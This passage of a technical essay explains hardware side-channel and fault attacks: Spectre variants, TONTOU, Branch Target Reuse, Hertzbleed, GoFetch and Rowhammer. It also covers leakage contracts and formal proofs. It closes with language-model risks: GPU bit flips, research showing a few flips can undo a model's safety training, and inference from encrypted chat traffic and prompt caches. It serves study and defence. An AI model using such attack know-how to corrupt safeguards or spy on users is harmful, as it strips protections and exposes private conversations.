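The bounds check worked as written. It rejected 2,500 because the limit was 16, and the program never received entry 2,500. By Reineke's definition the chip was correct too, even though the K leaked through the contents of the cache, which the instruction set does not cover. When the check fails, the *if* keeps the second line from affecting the program's results, but the chip may still run that line internally, which a programmer reading the code might not expect.

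So Intel had a point when it said that the chips were operating as designed. Kocher and colleagues, who discovered the attack, wrote that speculative execution violates the assumptions behind many security mechanisms, including the separation of processes, but they did not accuse Intel of failing to follow its own manual. They called for changes to processor designs and updates to instruction sets, so that hardware designers and programmers would share an understanding of what a chip may leak.

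Engineers at Google took a similar view in *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019). They write that these vulnerabilities are "not processor bugs", since they do not come from errata (the departures from specification that manufacturers list for each chip). They call the vulnerabilities "fundamental design flaws" and find it troubling that leading experts overlooked them for decades.

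Most people agree about what the chips do, but they dispute who should have to change something. If the design is sound, software has to work around it, and if the design is flawed, the manufacturers have to alter it. Meltdown makes Intel's position harder to defend. Kocher and colleagues treat it as specific to Intel, and AMD's processors, which run the same x86 instructions, checked permissions in time. Even on the leaking chips, the forbidden read ended in a trap and no register kept the value, so both companies could claim to have followed the specification. But AMD's chips show that a fast x86 processor did not have to leak in this way. Nobody could say the same about Spectre in 2018, because practically every fast processor speculated on branches.

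### Why Chrome stopped relying on the language

The Google team worked on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They point out that before Spectre, side channels revealed only what a program did in normal operation. A cryptographer could therefore protect a key by rewriting the few routines that handled it. Spectre leaks from computations that should never have happened, which puts all data in memory at risk, including data that no program is using.

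This was a serious problem for browsers. A web page can run scripts from several sources, and Chrome could open pages from different sites in one process, with a single page table. The page table could not keep the scripts apart, so the separation depended on the language. JavaScript doesn't let a script name a memory address, and V8 checks every array index. Some researchers had gone further and built operating systems in which programs shared one address space (the range of memory that one page table covers) and only the language kept them apart.

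Mcilroy and colleagues found that untrusted code could build a universal read gadget, which reads any location in the same address space. They constructed it from more than one of the known vulnerabilities, and after extensive work on defences in V8 they knew of no comprehensive way to prevent it in software. They concluded that on today's hardware speculative vulnerabilities "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality". A language can no longer guarantee secrecy, though it can still guarantee that a script will not change another script's data, because the processor discards whatever transient instructions compute.

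Taking away a precise clock does not solve the problem. The Google team describes a way to amplify a timing difference until a coarse clock can detect it. Suppose the attack takes 100 nanoseconds longer when a secret bit is 0 than when it is 1. A clock that ticks ten times per millisecond cannot register that difference, but if the script repeats the attack 10,000 times, the difference grows to a millisecond, or ten ticks. The team also argues mathematically that any machine, not just a particular chip, can leak if it has hidden state that affects its speed and gives programs a clock with a steady average rate.

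Google therefore changed Chrome's security model to process isolation, which aims to keep secrets and untrusted scripts in separate processes. Site isolation applies this to the web by giving each site its own process. If a site's script runs a universal read gadget, it can read only that site's data, because the process's page table doesn't map any other site's data. Site isolation uses more memory because every process needs its own copy of parts of the browser.

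*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) lists later attacks that run inside a browser. One works in both Safari and Chrome. Another stole login tokens from web applications in Firefox. A third, against a more recent version of V8, leaked the tags that some ARM chips attach to memory to catch programming errors.

Process isolation does not prevent branch-target injection if the attacker's and victim's processes share a branch predictor. Separate page tables stop the attacker's process from reading the victim's memory, but in this attack the victim's process does the reading.

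### TONTOU: the moment after the cleaning

The main defences against branch-target injection aim to clear or isolate the predictor before sensitive code runs. Newer processors do part of this in hardware by recording which privilege level each prediction belongs to, so that an ordinary program's entries should not influence the kernel. Semiconductor Engineering's *Compromising Spectre v2 HW Mitigations By Exploiting BPRC (ETH Zurich)* describes a 2025 attack on this scheme that exploits race conditions in the predictor, so the protection depends on which of two nearly simultaneous operations finishes first.

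In 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT attacked an assumption shared by several of these defences, that nothing hostile can happen between neutralising the predictor and executing the branch. Intel's and AMD's methods both rely on this assumption, but they neutralise the predictor at different times, as Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* explains. Intel does it on entry to the kernel, with a mechanism called eIBRS and, on some chips, a loop that also erases the history of recent branches. AMD's Safe RET does it inside the kernel, immediately before each return instruction (an indirect branch that goes back to wherever a function was called from).

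Trujillo and Yan named their attack TONTOU, for "Time-of-Neutralization to Time-of-Use". It uses timer interrupts, signals that make the processor stop its current work and run other code. Linux lets any user set timers to the nanosecond. The attacker schedules a rapid series of them, hoping that one fires in the gap after the cleaning. The code that handles the interrupt then refills the predictor with harmful entries, and when the kernel resumes, its supposedly protected branch goes where the attacker wants. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that with Safe RET the gap is only two instructions wide and typically lasts tens of nanoseconds.

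The pair caused the necessary mispredictions on two Intel and two AMD designs, but built a complete attack only for AMD's Zen 2. The test machine was an ordinary desktop running Linux 6.14 with all the default protections against Spectre v2 switched on. Kernel memory leaked with 92 per cent accuracy at 5.47 bytes per second, far slower than the Surface Pro's 10 kilobytes per second. In all ten attempts they located the kernel in memory, even though Linux randomises its position to make attacks harder. In five of the ten they also found and read the file that contains the password hashes, the scrambled form in which a computer stores passwords. A successful run took 18 minutes on average, long enough to read at most about 6,000 bytes at the measured rate, which can be enough for an attacker who knows where to look.

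AMD responded with a patch for Linux. Intel paid the researchers a bounty but told them it planned no further measures, because a real attack would depend on too many factors, such as whether the kernel contains a suitable gadget. The MIT results partly support Intel's position, since the attack needed special software conditions on Intel chips and nobody has shown a complete version.

### Branch Target Reuse: predictions for code that no longer exists

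Researchers at VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy published another attack at the end of September 2026. It targets just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. A JIT compiler regularly deletes code it no longer needs and puts new code in the same place. The processor makes sure it executes the new code correctly, but VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains that it may not delete the old branch predictions. A branch can therefore speculatively jump to where a deleted function began and land in the middle of the new code.

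The team's working exploits use cBPF, a small language in which programs can give filters to the Linux kernel, for instance to restrict what they themselves may ask of it. The kernel compiles these filters to machine code, so an ordinary user can make it generate code that contains numbers she has picked. An attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker installs a filter and runs it, and the predictor records the address where it starts.
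2. She removes the filter and installs a different one, which the kernel places in the same region of memory.
3. She triggers the branch again. The processor follows the old prediction and lands partway through an instruction of the new filter, among the bytes of one of her numbers.
4. Read from that point, the bytes form different instructions. She has chosen the numbers so that these instructions are a gadget, which the processor runs speculatively until it has corrected its mistake.

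Linux has a protection, off by default, that disguises such numbers. The team defeated it too, by hiding the gadget in the distances encoded in jump instructions.

Press reports disagree widely about how fast the attack is. Linuxiac reports about 8 bytes per second, which matches VUSec's own account of the exploit. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* cites the research paper for "expected" rates of 5.7 and 5.4 kilobytes per second on two Intel designs, but does not explain what those figures measure. The duration of the attack also fits the lower figure. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) says that it takes three to five minutes to get the administrator's password hash, which at 8 bytes per second means reading between 1,440 and 2,400 bytes. That is plausible because the exploit searches the kernel's list of running processes for the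 one that has just loaded the hash, and then searches only that process's pages. At 5.7 kilobytes per second, three minutes would yield about a megabyte. The rate to use for the working exploit is therefore 8 bytes per second.

The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, as with Rowhammer, and she still has to recover the password from the hash she obtains. The researchers saw stale predictions on every Intel, AMD and Arm processor they tried, but both complete exploits are for Intel processors.

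They also tested two JIT compilers outside the kernel. Firefox has not yet fully introduced site isolation, so data from other tabs can be in the same address space as a malicious page. Stale predictions survived in Firefox, and the team estimates a leak of tens of bytes per second, though it has not built a full attack. Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, has a strict mode designed to withstand Spectre. It uses arithmetic to force every address that an untrusted program reads into the permitted range, so there is no check for the processor to mispredict. The researchers made the processor jump past the arithmetic, straight to the read. GraalVM's own background activity overwrote the stale predictions too soon for a working attack, but the researchers do not regard that as a dependable defence.

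A Linux fix available since July clears the branch predictors on all cores, using an instruction called IBPB, when a new filter reuses memory from one that has already run. Oracle has randomised where GraalVM puts its code. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also considered using IBPB but decided to prioritise finishing site isolation.

The argument from 2018 over who should act has continued. Хакер's *Новая разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that only new hardware can eliminate attacks of this class, because current processors cannot keep their predictors synchronized with changing code. The manufacturers told VUSec that mechanisms such as IBPB already exist and that software should use them. That leaves the developers of each JIT compiler to work out when to clear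 the predictor, which slows their programs somewhat each time it is done.

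## Repairs: stronger specifications, constant-time code and proofs

VUSec and the chip manufacturers could not settle their dispute by consulting the instruction set, because it contains no guarantees about leaks. The obvious repair is to add them. Cryptographers began in the 1990s with a rule for programmers, and researchers have since drafted contracts that processors would also have to meet. How much secrecy such guarantees restore depends on whether anyone can list all the ways a chip leaks.

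### Kocher's timing attack and the constant-time rule

In 1996, twenty-two years before the Spectre paper, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker can work out a private key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. The attack needed little computing power and, besides the timings, often only the encrypted messages.

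RSA decryption, for example, raises an encrypted message *y* to a secret power *x* and keeps the remainder after division by a public number. A simple program works through the binary digits of *x*. At each digit it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by *y*. For *x* = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the results after each digit are *y*, *y*^3, *y*^6 and *y*^13. The total time reveals roughly how many 1s there are, but not where they are.

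To find their positions, the attacker uses the fact that some multiplications take slightly longer than others. Suppose she already knows the first few digits. For every message she has observed, she can calculate the running result at that point and tell whether a further multiplication by *y* would be slow. If the messages with a slow multiplication took longer in total, on average, the computer must have performed it, and the next digit is 1. If they didn't, the digit is 0. (This is a simplified version of the statistics.)

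Cryptographers responded with constant-time programming. *SoK*, a 2021 survey of software defences against Spectre by Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, reduces it to three rules. Secrets must not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program accesses, and the program must not pass them to instructions whose duration varies, such as integer division on many processors. The name is a little misleading, because running time can still depend on public information such as the length of a message.

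A constant-time version of the password check looks like this:

```
d = 0
for i = 0 to 7:
    d = d OR (guess[i] XOR password[i])
accept if d = 0
```

XOR gives 0 when two letters match, and OR preserves any difference found so far. The loop runs eight times for every guess. Similarly, a program that must hide which table entry it needs can read all the entries and select the right one by arithmetic.

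The rules work only if they cover every way a secret can affect timing on the chip in question. Lau and colleagues point out that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, shipped code that passed as secure because the analysis had ignored arithmetic instructions whose running time varies. Spectre opened a larger gap in the rules. Cauligi and colleagues explain that a program can obey all three rules and handle only public data, yet still leak a secret from elsewhere in memory when the processor speculates past a bounds check.

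### Hertzbleed: from data to power to time

Hertzbleed, an attack published in 2022, works without speculative execution. Changing a stored bit or the voltage on a wire takes energy, so the power a processor uses depends partly on the data it is handling. Attackers had exploited this since the 1990s, but they usually needed measuring equipment attached to the device. Modern processors also adjust their clock frequency to stay within limits on power and heat. Near those limits, a computation runs at a lower frequency when its data makes it use more power. It takes the same number of clock cycles, but each cycle lasts longer, so an attacker can measure the difference in running time remotely.

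The team attacked SIKE, a proposed encryption scheme, in constant-time implementations by Cloudflare and Microsoft. They sent a server many simultaneous requests, chosen so that if the next key bit had a particular value, the rest of the computation would operate mostly on zeros. Processing zeros takes less power, so the processor's frequency stayed higher and the replies came sooner. Extracting the full key took 36 hours for one implementation and 89 for the other. A mathematical attack broke SIKE a few weeks later, so the practical damage was small, but the channel does not depend on SIKE. Users can close it by switching off the processor's frequency boost, which makes everything slower.

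The implementations had followed the rules for constant-time code, but their developers had assumed that a constant number of cycles takes a constant amount of time, which is true only when the processor's frequency is constant.

### GoFetch: data treated as an address

GoFetch (2024) is an attack on Apple's M-series processors. Like other fast chips, these have prefetchers, circuits that predict which data a program will need and load it into the cache early. Most prefetchers look for patterns in the addresses a program has used, and in constant-time code those addresses do not depend on secrets. Apple's chips also have a prefetcher that examines the data itself. If a value in memory looks like an address, it fetches whatever is stored there, in case the program is about to use it. This prefetcher may therefore use a secret as an address, which a constant-time program never does.

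The attacker runs her own program on the same machine and supplies an input that the victim will combine with its key. She chooses the input so that an intermediate value will look like an address only if her guess about part of the key is right. Then she examines the cache to see whether the prefetcher has loaded data from that address, and moves on to the next part of the key. The researchers extracted keys from four constant-time implementations, including one of RSA. Extracting a 2048-bit RSA key took less than an hour.

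On the M3, software can turn this prefetcher off by setting a mode bit called DIT, for data-independent timing. Setting the bit does not turn it off on the M1 and M2.

### Comparing two runs

After each of these attacks, cryptographers could add another item to the list of things to avoid. Noninterference states the goal without a list. Take all the possible starting states of a machine, and write *s* ~ *s′* if two of them contain the same public data, though their secrets may differ. Let *O*(*p*, *s*) be everything the observer sees when program *p* runs from state *s*. Then *p* is noninterfering if, for all *s* and *s′*,

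*s* ~ *s′* implies *O*(*p*, *s*) = *O*(*p*, *s′*).

Reineke uses a small program to show how this differs from giving correct results. The program waits one second if a secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false, then returns 42 in both cases. If its specification is "return 42", every run is correct. The program is noninterfering for an observer who sees only the result, because she gets 42 from both starting states. An observer with a clock can also measure the delay and learn the secret. The program and its results are the same for both observers, and only *O* differs.

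No processor could make that program secure, because the delay is in the code. Other programs leak on some chips but not on others. Suppose a program reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker chooses. On a simple chip without a cache, both reads may take the same time whatever the addresses. On a chip with 32-byte cache lines, the second read is fast if the two addresses share a line, so by trying different addresses the attacker can potentially learn all but the last five bits of the secret address.

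An ordinary specification states what each run must produce, so a tester can check runs one at a time. Noninterference is a relation between two runs, so no single run can violate it. A chip designer can therefore replace a circuit with a faster one that gives identical results and passes every correctness test but leaks secrets.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Programmers can't apply the definition directly, since *O* depends on circuits whose details manufacturers keep to themselves. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, divide the problem in two. Their contract is an instruction set with labels added, and each label records what an instruction may give away, for instance the address it reads. Running *p* from *s* produces a list of labels, *C*(*p*, *s*), which anyone can work out without knowing how the chip is built.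 There are then two obligations:

- **The chip.** For every program *p* and all states *s* and *s′*, if *C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s′*), then *O*(*p*, *s*) = *O*(*p*, *s′*), provided the caches and predictors start out the same.
- **The program.** For all *s* ~ *s′*, *C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s′*).

Noninterference follows because two runs with the same public data produce the same list, so the observer sees the same thing in both. This doesn't require the programmer to know anything about caches or the chip designer to know which data is secret.

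Reineke applies this to his small processor with the shortcut for dividing by 0 or 1. The chip breaks a contract under which a division exposes only the number being divided, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 produce the same label but take 1 cycle and 32 cycles respectively. If the contract exposes the divisor instead, the chip satisfies it. A program that divides a secret by 7 then passes the check, since its label is always 7, while one that divides by a secret fails.

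This contract is stricter on programmers than necessary. If a secret divisor is always 5 or 9, the division takes 32 cycles either way, but the program still violates the contract. Reineke's more precise version exposes only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, so the program would pass. But that version restricts hardware designers more, because they could not add a shortcut for division by 2 to a later processor. IBM left timing out of the System/360 manual to keep that kind of freedom, and designers give up some of it under any leakage contract.

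Guarnieri and colleagues used their method to compare proposed defences against Spectre. They modelled a simple speculating processor with and without each defence and proved which contracts it satisfies:

| What the contract exposes | Processors that satisfy it | What remains for software |
|---|---|---|
| The path through the program and all addresses accessed, ignoring speculation | A simple one that does not speculate | The usual constant-time rules |
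| The same, including mispredicted paths | Speculating ones, with or without the defences | Constant-time rules for mispredicted paths as well |
| Path, addresses and every value loaded, ignoring speculation | Speculating ones with the defences | Bounds checks on untrusted code |

The third contract suits a browser. If bounds checks keep a script inside its own memory, the script can't obtain any information about data outside it. The contract is useless for cryptography, because an encryption program has to load its key, and the contract allows everything the program loads to leak. So a chip with these defences can still leak a key that a program loads properly and then uses on a mispredicted path. Descriptions of the defences had tended to treat the two uses separately, and the proofs showed how they differ.

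The team also extended Spectector, a program that automatically checks code against a contract, and tried it on eight very small x86 programs. The standard Spectre v1 code failed under the second contract but passed once the compiler had added a barrier, an instruction that stops speculation, after each branch. Cauligi and colleagues see a practical need for such checks because Microsoft's compiler, which used known dangerous patterns to decide where to add barriers, missed similar code that was just as vulnerable. Barriers at every load or branch would be safe but far too slow.

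The prefetcher in Apple's chips violates the first two contracts in the table. Two runs can follow the same path and use the same addresses, including on mispredicted paths, and still leave the caches in different states because the prefetcher responds to a loaded value that looks like an address in only one of them. Hertzbleed is harder to accommodate because a contract that covered it would have to expose something about the data that nearly every instruction handles. Cryptographers can work under such a contract by splitting each secret into random parts, none of which reveals anything alone, but this makes programs considerably slower, so even an accurate contract can leave programmers with very few efficient options.

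### Checking a real chip

Manufacturers have begun to make written promises about timing. Under Arm's DIT, Intel's similar DOIT mode and an extension to the open RISC-V instruction set, the time taken by the covered instructions should not depend on the data. But Reineke notes that under the Intel and RISC-V versions it may still depend on addresses and on constants within the instruction, and that none of the promises rules out variation caused by speculation. He considers it an open question how to express them as full contracts.

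Someone also has to verify that a chip satisfies its contract. Researchers have proved this for a few simple processors with published designs, such as Ibex, a small RISC-V core. For Ibex, one group also proved a contract that covers leakage through power consumption. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes a method that also generates the contract, then proves that it covers every leak in the design. These methods do not yet scale to commercial processors. Outsiders can't see those designs, and Reineke suspects that they are too complex for even the manufacturers to verify this way.

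For commercial chips, the remaining option is testing. The tool Revizor generates programs with pairs of inputs whose contract lists are equal, runs both inputs on a real chip, and compares the traces they leave. If the traces differ, the chip has violated the contract. Its developers used Revizor to find several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (2026) presents MALCOS, which builds a contract for a chip from observed leaks. Such a contract may omit a leak that no test triggered, so a programmer who relies on it could unknowingly write insecure code.

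Vague manuals make these repairs harder. Arm publishes its instruction set in machine-readable form, whereas the official x86 manuals use prose and pseudocode. *Escaping the Quicksand*, a 2026 draft by Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, argues that prose specifications are almost inevitably ambiguous and incomplete. It calls for specifications precise enough for a program to decide whether any observed behaviour is allowed. Engineers could then continually compare the specification with the product and correct whichever is wrong.

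### seL4 and time protection

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod count seL4, a small operating-system kernel, among the successes of this approach. In 2009 its developers in Sydney published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. A 2013 proof of confidentiality showed that, in a suitable configuration, the kernel enforces a form of noninterference between the programs it separates.

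Both proofs use a model of the hardware in which the processor carries out instructions correctly and memory keeps its contents. If Rowhammer flips a bit in one of seL4's page tables, the proofs are still valid, but they no longer apply to that machine. The developers also assume that devices able to write directly to memory are either trustworthy or under control. GPUBreach took over a computer through such a device, though on a different operating system. The confidentiality proof covers what a program can learn from the kernel's answers and from the memory it is allowed to read. It does not cover timing channels, because the model does not include time.

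Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser tried to close that gap in 2019 with what they called time protection, which would stop one program from affecting another's speed, much as memory protection stops it from touching another's data. Whenever a core switches from one protected program to another, their version of the seL4 kernel clears the core's own caches and predictors. Clearing takes longer if the first program has changed a lot of cached data, which would itself leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the second. The cache that the cores share is too large to clear at every switch. But the address of data in memory determines which part of that cache it can occupy, so the kernel gives each program only pages that belong in its own part. Each program also gets its own copy of the kernel's code, because a shared copy would leave traces in the cache.

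Time protection requires a chip that lets the kernel clear or divide every piece of hidden state. The team found state on Intel and Arm processors that they could not clear completely, and they could not divide the capacity of the connection between cores and memory. Heiser and his colleagues have therefore asked hardware designers for a new contract. Other researchers have since added a suitable clearing instruction to an open-source RISC-V core. Time protection also does not stop Kocher's original attack, which extracts secrets from how long the victim takes to respond.

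### A proof about Rowhammer

A proof can also allow for memory that fails. Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, a draft from the University of Sussex and Huawei, define a small programming language in which every read or write may also corrupt other locations at random. Consider this program:

```
x := 1
while true: y := y + 1
```

Under the normal rules, x stays at 1 because the loop never writes to it. But if x and y are in adjacent rows, the probability that x is still 1 falls with every round. Corruption can also change which instructions run. If a program copies y into x and then tests whether they are equal, a bit flip between the two steps can make it run code that should be unreachable.

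The defence that Berger and Naseredini study is physical separation. They call the distance over which an access can disturb other rows the blast radius. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. An access corrupts nothing outside its blast radius.
2. The program's variables all lie outside one another's blast radius, for example because there are unused guard rows between them.
3. The program accesses no other memory.

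If these hold, then after any number of steps the program's variables, remaining instructions and record of memory accesses are the same as they would have been without Rowhammer. The theorem holds however likely flips are, even if every access corrupts everything within its radius. The proof is written in Lean, software that checks every step, and has no gaps.

Under the same conditions, they also show that a program is noninterfering with Rowhammer if and only if it is noninterfering without it. Rowhammer therefore adds no new leaks, though a program that copies a secret into a public variable still leaks it.

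The model is crude in that a fault depends only on the present contents of memory and the location accessed, whereas a real cell loses charge over many activations. This is probably harmless, since the theorem already allows for total corruption at every access, and the authors expect to be able to extend the proof. Physical separation is much harder to establish, because manufacturers do not publish which rows are adjacent, chips rearrange addresses internally, and the blast radius has to be measured on each device. The Half-Double attack (2022) caused flips beyond the immediate neighbours of the rows it accessed. If an engineer had put one guard row between variables, believing that only adjacent rows were at risk, the machine would have been vulnerable even though the proof was valid.

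The theorem also covers only a single program and an observer who sees only the protected memory and the accesses to it. An attacker's program on the same machine would also have to keep its distance from that memory. RAMBleed (2020) showed that an attacker can infer a victim's bits from Rowhammer flips, because the chance of a flip depends on the data nearby. The theorem does not cover an attacker who looks for those flips in her own unprotected rows.

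### What a proof secures

Operating systems place the kernel at a random position in memory so that an attacker who finds a bug in it won't know which address to target. *On Kernel's Safety in the Spectre Era* (Davoli, Avanzini and Rezk, 2024) proves that if the range of possible positions is large enough, an attacker without special privileges has only a very small chance of making the kernel access memory it shouldn't. This result no longer holds when the model includes side channels and speculative execution.

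One of their examples is a kernel function that compares a number from the user with the address of a sensitive routine. The function always returns 0, but it runs through an empty loop first if the two match, so the user can recognize the right address by the longer running time. Speculation also lets an attacker keep guessing after a mistake. A wrong guess could normally crash the system, but if the processor reads the wrong address speculatively, it discards the error.

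Davoli and colleagues prove two further results in the larger model. The first is that a kernel is safe even without randomisation if its functions leak nothing about the layout of memory, but this condition would exclude practically every function that uses memory. The second result is more practical. If a kernel is safe without speculation, adding barriers before dangerous reads can make it safe with speculation too, but only if its original safety did not depend on randomisation.

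The first theorem is still correct. A proof of this kind establishes a property for any machine that behaves like the model, but people have to examine a particular machine to find out whether it does. For a small open-source core, they can sometimes do this with another proof, though that proof would start from a model of the circuits, which may not include power or heat. For a laptop processor, they have to rely on tests and the manufacturer's word.

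A stronger specification can still change what happens after a failure. If the processors' specification had ruled out the leaks Spectre exploits, Spectre would have been a violation of it. Testers could have looked for that violation before the chips went on sale, and customers could have held the manufacturers to the specification.

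## Language models running on hardware that errs and leaks

When a company reports that its language model refuses to help with a certain crime, the evidence is usually a set of tests on particular machines. Like the seL4 proofs, the conclusion depends on an assumption about hardware, in this case that the machines serving the public will compute the same replies. Users also assume that those machines will keep their conversations private. Language models mostly run on graphics cards, some of which are vulnerable to Rowhammer, and people reach them through services that can also leak information.

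### One flipped bit in a weight

A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it computes, and a large model has billions of them. One common way to store a weight is 16-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent *e* between 0 and 31, and ten hold a fraction *m* between 0 and 1,023. Leaving aside a few special cases, the value is

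±(1 + *m*/1024) × 2^(*e* − 15).

For the weight 0.5, *m* is 0 and *e* is 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the first of these five bits flips to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. This is 2^16 = 65,536 times its original value, an increase of a little under five orders of magnitude. The increase is sometimes given as 16 orders of magnitude, which confuses powers of 2 with powers of 10. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

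Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and most trained weights are well within that range. Flipping that bit to 1 can make a weight enormous. A model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so one enormous weight can dominate the sum, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues caused bit flips in GPU memory with an attack called GPUHammer. They hammered four banks of memory on each of three Nvidia cards, for 30 hours per bank. An RTX A6000, a workstation card, produced eight flips, while a laptop RTX 3080 and an A100 in the cloud produced none. The researchers could not say why, but the 3080's chips may withstand more hammering, and the A100 has a different type of memory that can correct single-bit errors before anyone sees them.

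The team then used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories. As Seaborn and Dullien had done with page tables, the attacker released a block of memory containing a vulnerable cell, and the victim's program loaded the classifier's weights into that block. Each 16-bit weight occupies a fixed pair of bytes, so a given cell always affects the same bit position in whichever weight is stored there.

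| Bit that flips | What 0.5 would become | Average accuracy afterwards (71.26% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit of the exponent (two cells) | 32,768 | 0.08% and 0.09% |
| Seventh bit of the fraction, counting from the lowest | 0.53125 | 71.24% |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | about 0.5005 | 71.24% |

Guessing at random among 1,000 categories would give 0.1 per cent accuracy, so the classifiers were useless after an exponent flip. The table shows the worst result of 50 attempts for each classifier, with a different weight in the vulnerable position each time. The attacker would not have needed all 50, because with one of the exponent flips the classifiers had on average lost more than 99 per cent of their accuracy within eight attempts.

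The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on one card with error correction off. None of the eight flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so classifiers stored in that format were not seriously damaged. In 2026, however, Lin and colleagues reported up to 23,500 times as many flips with GPUThor.

Coalson and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few bit flips can undo a language model's safety training. A model that still wrote fluently but had stopped refusing dangerous requests would be harder to spot than a classifier that gets almost every photograph wrong.

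### What an encrypted chat gives away

Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Most chat services send tokens to the user as they appear, protected by TLS, the encryption that websites use. TLS hides the content of a message but not its size, because encryption adds a constant to the message's length. If a service sends "Money", " laundering", " is" and " illegal" separately, someone watching the network can't read the words but can subtract the constant to learn that they have 5, 11, 3 and 8 characters, counting the spaces. She can also time the gaps between tokens.

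In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct likely replies. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to identify a conversation's topic, which also worked on some services that send several tokens together. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version to each of 28 models 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies, and trained programs to pick out the replies about money laundering. They tested these programs on versions of the question not used in training.

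They scored the programs on a scale where 100 per cent means perfect separation of the two groups. According to the paper's text, the score exceeded 98 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, but its results table lists only 12 above that level. The general finding still holds, because 17 models are above 97 per cent in the table.

On a real network, few conversations would be relevant to an eavesdropper, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering. They calculated that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper who settled for catching a fifth of those conversations would flag no others by mistake.

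This projection is fragile. For OpenAI's o1-mini, 100 per cent of the flagged conversations are relevant if she wants to catch a fifth of the relevant ones, but only 10.5 per cent are if she wants to catch half. A single false alarm among some 2,300 unrelated test questions would explain the drop, because with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one, that rate produces about four false alarms per relevant conversation. The 100 per cent figure therefore seems to mean only that a fairly small test happened to produce no false alarms. Microsoft also cautions in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its blog post about the research, that these figures are projections, limited by how much data the researchers collected and how varied it was.

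McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced protections by August, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a reply, and Mistral does something similar. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding reduced the score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending tokens in groups of five, or mixing in dummy messages, gave similarly modest reductions on OpenAI's version.

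Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to be a practical threat. The paper's other results partly support this. In an earlier test without padding, the same model scored 93.4 per cent, yet an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the relevant conversations would have been right about only 2.3 per cent of those she flagged. However, the attack improved with more training data, and the researchers tested only single questions, whereas a long conversation probably reveals more information. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory.

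TLS met its specification, since nobody decrypted anything. The leak falls outside what the specification guarantees, and it matters because chat services send their replies in small pieces whose sizes reveal information about the content.

### Timing a shared prompt cache

A model must process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of a reply. To save work, many companies use prompt caching, which means they keep the intermediate results for a while and reuse them if another prompt begins with the same text. Reuse makes the reply start sooner, so a customer who times it can tell whether the service has recently processed the same opening text. If all customers share one cache, she may learn about somebody else's prompt, much as an attacker using Flush+Reload learns which shared code a victim has used.

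Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for prompt caches shared between accounts. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt whose first 95 per cent was the same, and measured how long the second reply took to begin. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. Nobody else would have sent the same letters, so a consistent difference meant that the two accounts shared a cache.

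Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. At OpenAI this was a model that converts text into lists of numbers, mainly for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as both companies documented. When the researchers tried to tell cached from uncached prompts by a single reply time, their average precision was usually around 0.8, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1, but with very short prompts it fell to the level of guessing.

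An attacker could use this to check a suspicion, for example that someone has just submitted a particular long document. Gu and colleagues also tried to recover an unknown prompt piece by piece, as the attacker in the password example found "kestrels", but they failed because one more correct token made too little difference to the time. The attacker can't easily repeat the measurement either, because the service caches her own guess and answers it quickly the next time. Gu and colleagues thought a later attack might do better where she already knows most of the prompt, as with a standard form that contains a few personal details.

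Giving each customer a separate cache prevents customers from detecting each other's prompts. The company keeps most of the savings from caching, because different customers rarely send long prompts that begin identically. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the cache that the audit had found.

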